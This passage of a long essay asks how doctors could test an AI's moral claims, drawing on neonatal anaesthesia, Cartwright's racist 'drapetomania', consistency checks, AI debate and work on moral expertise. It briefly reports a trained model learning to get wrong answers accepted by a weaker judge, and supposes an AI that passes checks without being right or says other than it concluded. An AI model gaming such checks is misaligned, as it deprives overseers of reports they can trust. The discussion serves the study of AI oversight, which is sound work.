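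Practice changed, although the trial was not the only cause. The American Academy of Pediatrics published a statement on anaesthesia for newborns in 1987, which Tyler attributes to concerns unrelated to Anand's study. *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers* reports that 13% of the anaesthetists in the earlier British and Irish survey had thought that newborns feel no pain, and that by 1996 none did. *Neonatal pain* (1993), a survey of 352 specialists in newborn medicine, found that most of them always recommended anaesthesia during surgery. *Changes in Physicians' Perceptions and Practices on Neonatal Pain Management* reports that 96% of doctors surveyed in 2000 and 99% in 2019 gave painkillers or sedatives after major operations on newborns.

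This near-unanimity does not prove that newborns feel pain, since doctors were also confident when they believed the opposite. But the case for anaesthesia is strong, because newborns plausibly feel pain, the pain would be very bad, and the drawbacks of the drugs are now small in comparison. Anand and Hickey argued in much this way that "humane considerations should apply as forcefully" to babies as to older patients.

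### Cartwright's disease of running away

Samuel Cartwright, in *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race* (1851), claimed to have discovered a disease that made enslaved people run away. He called it drapetomania, from the Greek words for a runaway slave and for madness, and gave running away as its "diagnostic symptom".

Along with the diagnosis, Cartwright claimed that God had made Black people to be submissive, and that masters should feed, house and protect them but punish anyone who tried to be a master's equal. The Jim Crow Museum's *Drapetomania* (2005) explains that he thought his diagnoses justified slavery as both a treatment the enslaved needed and a moral duty for their masters.

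If the disease Cartwright proposed existed, some enslaved people would run away, and they did. Opponents of slavery were just as sure that some would, because people who are whipped and forced to work have an obvious reason to leave. The probability of some escapes was practically 1 whether or not the disease existed, so the likelihood ratio was also practically 1 and the escapes were not evidence for the disease. An abolitionist who claimed that running away was a sign of health and that slavery ought to end could have made the same prediction. Cartwright's moral view was an irrelevant conjunct, an extra claim that the prediction did not depend on.

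The diagnosis was also circular. The hospital's AI can label an operation K before anyone knows how the patient will sleep, but Cartwright had no comparable way to identify the disease before someone fled. He said that people usually became "sulky and dissatisfied" beforehand, but so would anyone planning to escape. Somebody could have tested his diagnoses like the AI's labels, by checking whether adding them improved forecasts of who would flee based on ordinary facts, such as how often a master used the whip and how far away the nearest free state was.

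Cartwright also claimed, more boldly, that masters who followed his advice could prevent almost all escapes, even next to a free state. This could have turned out false, unlike the claim that some people would flee. But even if it had proved true, it would not have shown whether people fled because of a disease or because they wanted freedom. People who wanted freedom would also have less reason to leave if they had enough food, a house for their family and protection from abuse, and they might be afraid to try if they expected a whipping.

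Cartwright could also explain away counterexamples. He said that slaves ran away from masters who were cruel or treated them as equals, but never from masters who kept good discipline. If someone fled from an apparently well-disciplined plantation, he could decide that the owner had been a little too harsh or a little too friendly. A fair test would have needed someone else to sort the masters into these groups before learning which of them lost slaves. Nobody did this, and Cartwright gave no figures.

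Some of his contemporaries saw what was wrong. The editorial *Dr. Cartwright on "Drapetomania"* (1854), in a medical journal, pretended to take the disease seriously. It said that patients always travelled north, and suggested that a kind of electricity had aligned them with the magnetic pole. Once patients had crossed the Great Lakes, it reported, their symptoms disappeared, and they danced and never wished to go back. It added that schoolboys who played truant had a similar disease, for which teachers also prescribed whipping.

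The joke contains a better test than any Cartwright proposed. A desire to escape slavery would easily explain why runaways would go north rather than south and stop at the Canadian border, but a mania for running away would not. The editorial gives no figures either, but records of where runaways went and whether they returned would have helped to decide between the explanations.

Cartwright did try to rule out a competing explanation for another supposed disease, which he said made Black people careless and destructive. Northern doctors blamed slavery for this behaviour. He replied that free Black people were the most affected, so slavery could not be the cause. This was a useful comparison because the two explanations predict different results. But he relied on his own impressions, and he already believed that nearly every free Black person without a white supervisor was ill. He also claimed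 that the disease left visible marks on the body, so other doctors could have tested his comparison by looking for these marks without knowing who was free and who was enslaved.

### What an observer could have used at the time

Reputation would have been a poor guide in these disputes. In 1852 a notice titled *Dr. Samuel A. Cartwright* called him "one of the most eminent physicians of the South" and praised his judgment and moral character. The Jim Crow Museum says the journal that first published his report was reputable. Anand began the work on newborns as a doctoral student, and colleagues were unenthusiastic.

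A suspicious observer might have looked at motives. In a letter that Altonen has transcribed, Cartwright hoped that his findings would be useful in politics and help to save the Union. *I Can't Breathe*, a recent article on racism and health, treats the diagnosis as an invention to uphold slavery. But people with bad motives are sometimes right, so a motive is mainly a reason to insist on a better test. The observer could have learned more by asking the same questions about both claims:

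| Question | Fentanyl for newborns | Drapetomania |
|---|---|---|
| Was the result much less likely if the factual claim was false? | Yes, for the claim that fentanyl reduces the stress response | No, everyone expected escapes |
| Could anyone identify the cases without knowing the outcome? | Yes, from the drugs each baby received | No, escape was itself the diagnosis |
| Who decided which cases to compare? | Chance assigned the babies to groups | Cartwright sorted the masters himself |
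| Did the advice rest on a value that the affected people share? | Babies cannot answer, but adults want pain relief for themselves | No, the runaways rejected a life of submission |
| What happens if people follow the advice and it is wrong? | Babies receive a drug that carries some risk | People are whipped and remain enslaved |

Asking about the evidence would have been enough to expose drapetomania as bad science, but not to settle the moral question. Suppose Cartwright had run an excellent trial, in which he randomly assigned a hundred plantations to his regime or their usual one, an abolitionist counted the escapes, and his regime cut them by nine tenths. He would have shown that his regime prevented escapes, but not that masters had a right to prevent them.

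Cartwright's argument assumed that submission was good for enslaved people. He took this assumption from his reading of the Bible and from the interests of slaveholders, not from anything he observed in his patients. The word "disease" concealed the assumption, because calling a condition a disease normally implies that the person would be better off without it. An AI that called K "unhealthy" could hide a moral premise in the same way.

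Popularity isn't enough to justify a bridge premise either. Many white people in Louisiana in 1851 would have agreed that Black people ought to be submissive, so an observer who asked only them would have found the premise widely accepted. The observer should also have asked the people who would have to live by it. Those who had escaped knew both slavery and freedom, as the volunteers in the hospital example know both kinds of sedation, and if the editorial was right that they never wanted to go back, they clearly preferred freedom.

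The AI's warning about K resembles both cases. If no patient ever complains, the patients are like the newborns, who could not report what happened to them, and changing the timing of some drugs is a small burden if it might prevent harm. But the patients are also content with K, and the AI would be telling them that they are wrong about their own good, as Cartwright told the people he diagnosed. The hospital can reduce this danger by letting patients refuse L, but the AI would repeat Cartwright's mistake if it then described their refusal as a symptom of K.

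## Cross-examination for consistency

Cartwright always knew how a case had ended before he judged it. An interviewer could have described a plantation to him in full and asked whether its owner kept good discipline, then described it again a week later and added that three people had fled. If Cartwright had said yes the first time and called the owner too harsh the second, he would have contradicted himself, and the interviewer could have noticed this without knowing any medicine. The hospital can question the AI about K in the same way. The doctors can often see that two of its answers contradict each other, even when they can't judge whether either one is true.

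### Four kinds of question

The interviewer puts each question to a fresh copy of the AI with no memory of the other questions, because otherwise the AI could repeat its earlier answers.

1. Describe the same case in different words. The interviewer asks whether the hospital may use K on a patient who has no other safe option, and later on a patient for whom every alternative is dangerous. The answers should match.
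2. Change a detail that the AI called irrelevant. If it has said that a patient's age makes no difference to whether K is wrong, the interviewer changes the age from 40 to 60 and leaves the rest of the description alone.
3. Reverse the order. The interviewer asks whether K or L is worse, and then whether L or K is worse.
4. Ask what follows from an answer, and test that. Suppose the AI says that ten minutes of K is worse than five, and that five minutes of K is worse than a day of severe nausea. It should then say that ten minutes of K is worse than the nausea.

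An AI that answered "avoid K" to everything would do well on the first two, so the interviewer should also change details that the AI says do matter and check that its answers change. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes a similar proposal by the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and other universities. They want tests that vary both details that matter and details that don't, along with the wording and format of the question. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

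A program can do some of this questioning. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes one that breaks a model's explanation of an answer into simple statements and writes yes-or-no questions whose answers should follow from them. It then compares the model's replies with the expected ones. The program works from the wording of the explanation, so it could question an AI about K without understanding K.

The most useful implications concern things the doctors can observe. If the AI says in one session that K never occurs under a certain drug, the doctors can check whether it has labelled any operations with that drug as K. If it says that K raises a hormone, they have another prediction, which they can test by measuring the hormone.

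### The rule behind the questions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give a general form for such checks. Let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be questions and let $y_1, y_2, \dots$ be their true answers, which nobody knows. A consistency rule has the form

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(y_1, y_2, \dots).$$

If questions stand in relation $P$, their true answers must stand in relation $Q$. People have to be able to recognise both relations, but they don't need to know the answers. For example, a team can only win the World Cup if it gets through the group stage, so a model that gives a team a 50% chance of winning the tournament should give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the model gives it only a 40% chance of getting through, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

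For K, relation $P$ might be "these two files record the same operation", and relation $Q$ might be "the two operations deserve the same verdict". People can be sure that $P$ implies $Q$ because one operation cannot be both wrong and not wrong. But the doctors believe that age is irrelevant to K only because the AI told them so. If the AI condemns K for a patient of 40 and accepts it for a patient of 60, both verdicts could be correct and its statement about age could be wrong.

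Fluri and colleagues tested chess programs because people know the rules of chess but cannot judge a superhuman program's individual evaluations. One program, Leela Chess Zero, rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When a position has no pawns and neither king can castle, turning or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. Yet Leela's ratings differed by more than 0.05 on 20.2% of 200,000 such positions. When the researchers instead swapped White's and Black's situations in 400,000 positions from real games, the ratings differed by that much only 0.4% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the pawnless positions were random arrangements of pieces, and the researchers applied seven transformations to each and recorded the largest difference, which gave Leela more chances to fail.

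Most of the differences were small, and only 0.09% of the pawnless positions had one above 0.5. But in one position, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move Leela recommended.

The researchers also tried an adversarial search, which repeatedly modified the positions that had produced the largest differences. In a stronger version of Leela, this search found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random search. But random search found more differences above 0.05 (15.0% against 8.9%). An interviewer looking for serious contradictions should therefore ask slight variations of the questions that drew the AI's most inconsistent answers, instead of choosing every question at random.

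Leela played far better than any human while making these mistakes. Similarly, an AI that contradicts itself about K might still be right about most operations.

The same 2023 paper tested language models that are now long out of date. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 denied a suspect bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. In 10.9% of cases, the probabilities GPT-4 gave for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. Telling GPT-4 to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%, but rewording a question then changed its answer by more than 0.2 for 17.3% of events, up from 12.5%. Fluri and colleagues consider this only slight evidence, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that an AI that passes one check will pass another.

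### How consistent are AI moral judgments?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, 2026) studied 2,939 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were to blame. They had one model rewrite the posts in various ways, then collected 129,156 verdicts from four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Removing a sentence, adding an irrelevant one or altering a trivial detail changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is about the rate expected from chance, because the models gave differing verdicts on 4–13% of posts when they judged the same text three times. But telling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. In a smaller sample of unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8%.

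In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. This may not be a strict contradiction, since his confidence was perhaps weak evidence of how he had behaved. But the order in which a model gives its verdict and its explanation is not evidence about the quarrel.

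The models were much more stable on clear cases. Alterations changed 8.9% of the verdicts that blamed only the other person, but 50.6% of those that blamed everyone. The hospital doesn't know whether K is a clear case for the AI, so it should ask each question several times without any change to distinguish the effect of the wording from ordinary variation.

Newer models seem less sensitive to wording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of reworded dilemmas. Every model gave the same verdict on at least nine of the ten pairs, whether or not it reasoned first. With only ten pairs, the true rates could differ from the measured ones by some 20 percentage points. The study also changed demographic details of the people in ten other dilemmas. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict in three when it answered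 immediately and in one when it reasoned first.

Giving an AI a single moral theory to apply may not make its answers consistent. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models to reason as utilitarians, as followers of moral rules, or as believers in the importance of good character. They asked three versions of each question, translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between them. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. The highest rates may overstate the problem, because the versions raised slightly different moral tensions, which a sensible person might resolve differently. The translation into logic might also have introduced some contradictions.

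### Questioning witnesses separately

In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders accuse her of adultery with a young man under a tree in her garden. The assembly believes them and condemns her to death. Then Daniel separates the elders and asks each one which tree it was. One says a mastic tree and the other says an oak, and the assembly frees Susanna. Daniel could expose the contradiction without knowing what happened in the garden, because the elders had not agreed on this detail when they planned their accusation.

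If the garden had had ten kinds of tree and both elders had named the same one, that would have been some evidence in their favour, since two liars guessing at random would match only one time in ten. But elders who had planned their story more carefully would also have matched. Agreement between two copies of an AI would be weaker evidence than agreement between random guessers, because the copies have the same training. If one would invent an oak, the other probably would too.

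In 1988 the computer scientists Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced proofs in which a verifier questions provers who may have prepared together but cannot communicate during the questioning. The verifier can catch them lying by asking them different questions whose answers have to be consistent.

Suppose two provers claim that three colours are enough to colour a certain map so that no neighbouring countries match. The map has four countries, and each borders all the others, so the claim is false. (Anyone can see this on such a small map, but the test works in the same way on one that is too large to check.) The verifier puts the provers in separate rooms and does the following:

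1. The verifier picks one of the six borders at random and asks the first prover for the colours of the two countries that share it.
2. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of those two countries and asks the second prover for its colour.
3. The verifier rejects the claim if the first prover gives both countries the same colour, or if the provers give different colours for the country they have in common.

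The second prover hears about only one country and doesn't know which border the verifier chose. Its possible answers therefore amount to a complete colouring of the map, and with three colours for four countries, two neighbours must match. If the verifier picks the border between them, the first prover has to give them different colours, and so must disagree with the second prover about at least one of them. The verifier catches the provers with a probability of at least

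$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{12}$$

in each round, and they survive sixty rounds with a probability of at most $(11/12)^{60}$, or about 0.5%. A single prover who heard both questions could simply invent two suitable colours each time.

The hospital can put separate questions to copies of its AI, but it cannot get the same guarantee. If the provers had a colouring that gave consistent answers to every possible question, that colouring would prove their claim about the map. But an AI could give perfectly consistent answers about K even if K were harmless.

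### Cross-examination in AI debate

Separate questioning also has a role in AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments from 2019 in which people played the debaters and argued about physics puzzles. The dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by making vague claims, then saying they had meant something else when an opponent attacked one.

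The researchers therefore let each debater question copies of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who could not communicate with one another. A liar must then either decide on every detail in advance, which lets the opponent look for the flaw, or make details up when questioned and risk a contradiction. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) notes that this is easy to arrange with a language model, because one can query the same model with the earlier messages removed.

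In theory, cross-examination can also save the judge a great deal of work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation made of $s$ simple steps, each of which combines two earlier values of 0 or 1. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. Her opponent, Bob, points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob means, then checks only that step's result and the two values that went into it. This requires at most

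$$\log_2 s + 3$$

binary digits. For a calculation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 digits.

This only helps if the judge can check the step that Bob picks. If Alice's argument about K is a million steps long and Bob disputes the one that says "operations with feature F are wrong", skipping the other steps doesn't help the doctors, because they can't check that one. Barnes and colleagues found another difficulty. An argument may be so large that even the honest debater cannot find the flaw in it.

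Recent experiments with debate have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, after arranging for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser that argued for one answer did not help (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When weaker AI models were the judges, debate sometimes raised their accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

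*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used code and logic puzzles, and added a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed solution. The critic helped the judge in three of five model pairs. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to accept the critic's view instead of checking. In preliminary tests, letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference.

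Critics can also mislead the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answers. The model learned to get wrong answers accepted when there was no critic, and adding one kept the judge reliable for much longer. But the researchers had to limit each criticism to 150 words, because in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

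All these experiments had correct answers to compare with the judge's decisions. If the hospital staged a debate about K, the doctors could find out which side persuaded them, but not whether that side was right. They would also have trouble checking the critic's objections for themselves, as the successful judges did in the study by Elasky and colleagues.

### What a pass is worth

Consistent answers may all be false. If the AI answers a thousand questions about K and L without a contradiction, swapping the two labels throughout would leave its answers just as consistent. The doctors could tell which version to believe only from answers that involve something they already know or value.

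Developers can also make a model more consistent without improving its moral judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small model argue about dilemmas from classic novels. The model compared its own arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 14.3% of difficult dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards.

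Its other results were no better or slightly worse. In everyday conflicts, it still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, previously 45.3%), even when it was given both sides' versions. That is also a contradiction, but reversing the order of the options does not reveal it. The model also accepted the questioner's framing of a problem more often. When it had to choose the moral of a fable from five options, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. This is the clearest evidence because each fable has an agreed answer. The results come from one small model, but they show that consistency and accuracy can move in opposite directions.

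A simple calculation shows how much the doctors can learn. Suppose that if the AI's view of K is false, there is an even chance that it is a muddle and an even chance that it is a consistent mistake. A muddled view has one chance in ten of surviving each round of questions, while a true view and a consistent mistake always survive. After $n$ rounds without a contradiction, the likelihood ratio in favour of the AI's view is

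$$\frac{1}{0.5 \times 0.1^n + 0.5}.$$

The likelihood ratio is 1.8 after one round and 1.98 after two, and it never exceeds 2. A doctor who began with a probability of 0.10 would reach only about 0.18, even after a thousand rounds. The first rounds are useful because they rule out confusion. Later rounds add little, because a consistent mistake will always pass them, as will a model that has learned to say whatever passes the checks.

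*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting an AI's claim only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim. The map test is such a check, since a false claim passes each round at most eleven times in twelve. Questioning for consistency gives no such limit for K.

### Two witnesses and two copies

The doctors might ask a second AI about K and feel reassured if it agrees with the first. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves that this is sometimes worth nothing. Let $H$ be the claim that K is wrong, let $X$ mean that the first AI asserts it, and let $Y$ mean that the second does. The likelihood ratio for both assertions together is

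$$\frac{P(X \wedge Y \mid H)}{P(X \wedge Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X \wedge H)}{P(Y \mid X \wedge \neg H)}.$$

The first fraction is the evidence from the first AI. The second is the evidence the other AI adds once the doctors know what the first one said.

Suppose each AI, considered alone, would assert $H$ with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 4. If both assert $H$ and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 = 16. But if the second AI is a copy of the first, it will agree with the first whether $H$ is true or false. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the combined ratio is still 4, and it would stay at 4 even with a hundred copies.

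| Who supports the claim | Likelihood ratio | A doctor's probability, starting from 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 4 | 0.31 |
| Two copies of it | 4 | 0.31 |
| Two AIs, where the second copies the first half the time | 6 | 0.40 |
| Two independent AIs | 16 | 0.64 |

In the third row, the second AI repeats the first one's answer half the time and judges independently otherwise. It therefore agrees with a true assertion with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and with a false one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so its agreement contributes a factor of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

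Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe everything he says. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but hearing from them adds nothing to hearing from him. This is true even if the followers don't always agree with him. If a follower repeats the guru's opinion 40% of the time, whether or not it is true, the second fraction is 0.4/0.4, which is still 1. A second source's agreement adds support only if the source is more likely to agree with a true opinion than with a false one.

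Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second source may have reached its view independently, like an eyewitness who stood on the other side of the street. Or it may have listened to the first source's reasons, looked hard for objections and found that they failed. The hospital could try both approaches, by consulting an AI from another developer, with different training data, and by asking one to do its best to refute the first AI's account of K.

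Neither is easy to arrange. Different developers train their models on much of the same text, so two models may have absorbed the same mistake. The four models in the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva agreed on 70.8% of posts on average, so they were clearly not copies. But we can't tell from this whether they were more likely to agree when they were right. To find out, the doctors would need questions about K with known answers, which they don't have.

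The interviewer can still use copies to find errors, because if two copies answer the same question differently, at least one is wrong. If they give the same answer, the doctors should count it as one opinion.

### Coherence and truth

People often find a story more convincing when its parts support one another. A detective who learns that the butler had a motive, bought a knife and left the house at midnight feels surer of each fact because the others fit it. Some philosophers have argued that such coherence is a sign of truth in general. If they were right, we should be more willing to believe an AI whose many claims about K fitted together.

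Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no ranking of sets of claims by coherence alone will always identify which of two sets people should end up believing more. This holds even if the two sets are equally probable at the start and come from equally reliable, independent sources. For some pairs, which set people should believe more depends on how reliable the sources are.

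An invented example shows how this happens. Three independent AIs each make one claim about K. In set A, the claims tend to stand or fall together. In set B, either all three are true or exactly one is. Both sets have a 10% chance of being entirely true before anyone hears from the AIs:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true, before the reports | 10% | 10% |
| One false | 10% | 0% |
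| Two false | 0% | 90% |
| All three false | 80% | 0% |
| All three true, after reports with a likelihood ratio of 4 each | 73% | 64% |
| All three true, after reports with a likelihood ratio of 20 each | 95% | 98% |

If the AIs are only moderately reliable, set A is more likely to be true, because three of them are unlikely to be wrong at once. If they are very reliable, even one false report is unlikely, and the main risk for set A is the 10% chance that exactly one of its claims is false. Set B has no such risk, so it is then more likely to be true. Someone who looked only at how well the claims fit together could not know which set to prefer.

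Erik Olsson reached a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005). He also emphasised that agreement raises the probability of a claim only if the sources are at least partly independent and each has some credibility of its own. Suppose a hundred people independently toss coins to guess whether K is wrong, and every coin lands heads. Each guess has a likelihood ratio of 1, so their combined ratio is also 1, and the agreement doesn't change the probability that K is wrong.

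The hospital's AI has trouble meeting either condition. Its answers all come from one system, so they are not independent. The doctors also have no reason yet to think its moral judgments about K are better than guesses, and coherence among the guesses would not give them one. If they find a reason elsewhere, coherence becomes more useful, because a contradiction would then show which parts of a generally trustworthy account need rechecking.

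### When an honest view looks inconsistent

The AI could object that the doctors aren't qualified to recognise a contradiction. A physicist might say that a car going round a roundabout is accelerating while its speed stays at 30 kilometres an hour. This is consistent in physics, where a change of direction counts as acceleration, but it sounds like a contradiction to someone who thinks accelerating means going faster. Similarly, someone with no concept of consent might see a surgeon and a mugger each cut a person with a knife, and conclude that people who condemn only the mugger are inconsistent.

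If K depends on concepts that people lack, some of the AI's correct verdicts could look inconsistent in the same way. It might condemn K in one patient and accept it in another who seems identical. If the hospital counted every such pair as an error, it would prefer an AI that follows a simple but false rule to one that follows a complicated but true rule.

But the objection does not apply to every contradiction. If the AI is given the same recording and the same question twice and gives opposite verdicts, no missing concept can reconcile them, because the cases do not differ. The objection is also weak when the AI has broken a rule it stated in plain words. If it called age irrelevant and then changed its verdict because of age, its view may be consistent but badly expressed. The doctors would still have to stop relying on its explanations, and they have nothing else to rely on.

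Cases are difficult when the AI says that two patients differ in a further respect, F, that people cannot see. The doctors can treat this as a new reality claim. They ask a copy of the AI to mark many operations as having F or lacking it, and an outsider seals the list. The interviewer then asks other copies for their verdicts and collects pairs of similar operations that received opposite verdicts. The AI may use F to excuse a pair only if the sealed list marks one operation as having F and the other as lacking it. If F were a random label on half the operations, it would excuse any given pair about half the time, and all of ten separate pairs about once in a thousand attempts.

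An AI could pass this test by marking F on every operation it was already inclined to excuse. The doctors would then know that its exceptions follow a stable pattern, so they should not dismiss those exceptions as slips. They would still have no reason to think that F makes a moral difference.

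## From a good record to trust on moral questions

The AI's record might give the doctors such a reason. If it has been right about many things they could check, they may believe it about something they can't, as a patient trusts a surgeon about an operation. The predictions about nightmares and hormones would then support the importance claim indirectly, by making the AI more credible.

### Checking an expert without being one

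Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably decide to trust an expert. A novice is someone whose own opinions on a subject aren't good enough to rely on. The novice can't follow the expert's reasons for a claim, but may have other grounds for thinking those reasons are good. Suppose your eyes are closed and somebody nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe the descriptions. If you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, you lose that reason, although you have learned nothing about the cars that passed.

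Goldman thinks an expert's past successes may be the best evidence a novice can get. Novices can check some of them without being experts themselves, because a statement that laypeople can't judge at one time can be obvious to them later. In 2000, for example, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. If someone's predictions of this kind keep turning out to be true, novices can conclude that this person has information and methods they lack, without knowing what these are.

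Novices can check repairs the same way, since a driver who can't fix an engine can still see that it runs again after a mechanic works on it. Luck is unlikely to explain a success when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands. Novices can also extend their trust from a proven expert to the people that expert has trained or vouches for. Goldman admits that novices often can't check an expert's record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to investigate a witness's past work.

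The AI's sealed predictions fit this account well. Nobody at the hospital could judge them when the AI made them, but the nurses could a few months later. After enough successes, the doctors may conclude that the AI knows something about sedated patients that they do not. But a record is evidence of expertise only in the subject it covers. Astronomers who predict every eclipse correctly have earned trust about astronomy, but that doesn't make them experts on whether a city ought to close its schools for the day. And ordinary people may never be able to see whether K is wrong.

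### What the record adds to a moral opinion

The AI's opinion could still be evidence. The doctor gave a real difference between K and L a 0.2 chance of mattering, which no number of hormone readings could raise. Suppose that this figure gives no weight yet to the AI's moral opinion. A reliable moral judge would condemn K with probability 0.9 if K is wrong and 0.1 if it isn't, and an unreliable one would condemn it half the time in either case. If $g$ is the probability that the AI is reliable, its condemnation of K has a likelihood ratio of

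$$\frac{0.9g + 0.5(1-g)}{0.1g + 0.5(1-g)} = \frac{0.5 + 0.4g}{0.5 - 0.4g}.$$

| Probability that the AI is a reliable moral judge | Likelihood ratio of its verdict | Chance that K is wrong, if the difference is real (initially 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 2.3 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.69 |

The AI's word can therefore do what the hormone readings could not, provided the doctors have reason to rely on it. Correct predictions give them that reason only if they raise $g$. Suppose a reliable moral judge would have a record this good with probability 0.9, and an unreliable one with probability 0.3. The record then triples the odds that the AI is reliable, raising $g$ from 0.25 to 0.50. But perhaps any AI that can sort sedation recordings would forecast this well, whatever the quality of its moral judgment. The two probabilities are then equal, and $g$ stays at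 0.25 however long the record grows.

An AI can be unreliable because it has bad moral judgment, or because it says something other than what it has concluded. The doctors need evidence against both.

### The missing check on moral experts

Sarah McGrath, who argued that observations can confirm moral claims, is much less hopeful about identifying moral experts. In *Sarah McGrath*, a podcast interview by Pierson and Gibert, she compares moral advisers with weather apps and cobblers. People who know nothing about meteorology or leather can still tell which app is reliable by going outside and which cobbler is good by wearing the shoes. But the philosophers Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard hold opposing moral theories and give different answers to many questions, and to decide which is more reliable, people have to use their own moral judgment, which is what they hoped the expert would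 improve. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) quotes McGrath's earlier statement of the problem, that we lack an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy".

Pierson adds that someone with a terrible sense of direction can still discover who has a good one, whereas people with bad moral judgment will tend to pick advisers who share it. The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls this the credentials problem, in which only people who don't need a moral expert can recognise one.

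Meeting a list of qualifications isn't enough to show that someone can be trusted on moral questions. Singer proposes five conditions for moral expertise: reasoning logically, understanding moral concepts, knowing the main ethical theories, knowing the relevant facts and having time to think. McGrath replies that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify, and that professors who meet all five conditions still disagree. As far as anyone can tell from its answers, an AI can meet them too.

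A moral theory might earn trust by predicting people's convictions about particular cases. People already test theories this way, as when they test utilitarianism against the case of a surgeon who cuts up one patient to save five. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, points out that rival physicists usually agree about what the instruments show, whereas people turn to a moral expert when the moral equivalent of the instrument reading is itself in dispute. They are therefore partly asking what they ought to "observe". The doctors can't test a theory this way on K, because they have no convictions about K for it to predict.

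Cholbi also separates having moral knowledge from being someone others have good reason to believe. He imagines an expert who judges every case correctly but thinks morality has no general principles. This expert can't explain a verdict by citing a principle or comparing it with other cases, so people who need advice would not know how much to trust the verdict. An AI that was right about K but could not explain why in terms people understand would be in the same position.

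McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents the oddness of relying on others in moral matters as a difficulty for realists. If there are deep moral facts, some people should be better than others at finding them, and believing them should be no stranger than believing a geographer. Yet most of us would be surprised by a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but gives it up because his wife says it is immoral. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* answers that relying on others' moral judgment seems suspicious because we regard other people as our equals in it, and it is odd to give up one's own view for an equal's. If that is right, people have no general reason to refuse advice from a better moral judge, but the hospital would still have to show that the AI is one.

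McGrath (2023) raises a different problem. Even when people gain moral knowledge by taking someone's word, they can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. This seems a minor problem in the hospital, because if K really harms patients, they are better off when the staff avoid it, whether or not the staff understand why.

### Moral views that people later accepted

McGrath regards the lack of an independent check as a difference of degree. People get some feedback, because unjust policies often make life worse, and unrest is some evidence that a society is unjust. The hospital could look for similar feedback by following the AI's advice on other matters and seeing whether patients and staff fare better. Such feedback only covers wrongs that make somebody's life visibly worse, and K doesn't do that in the second version of the example.

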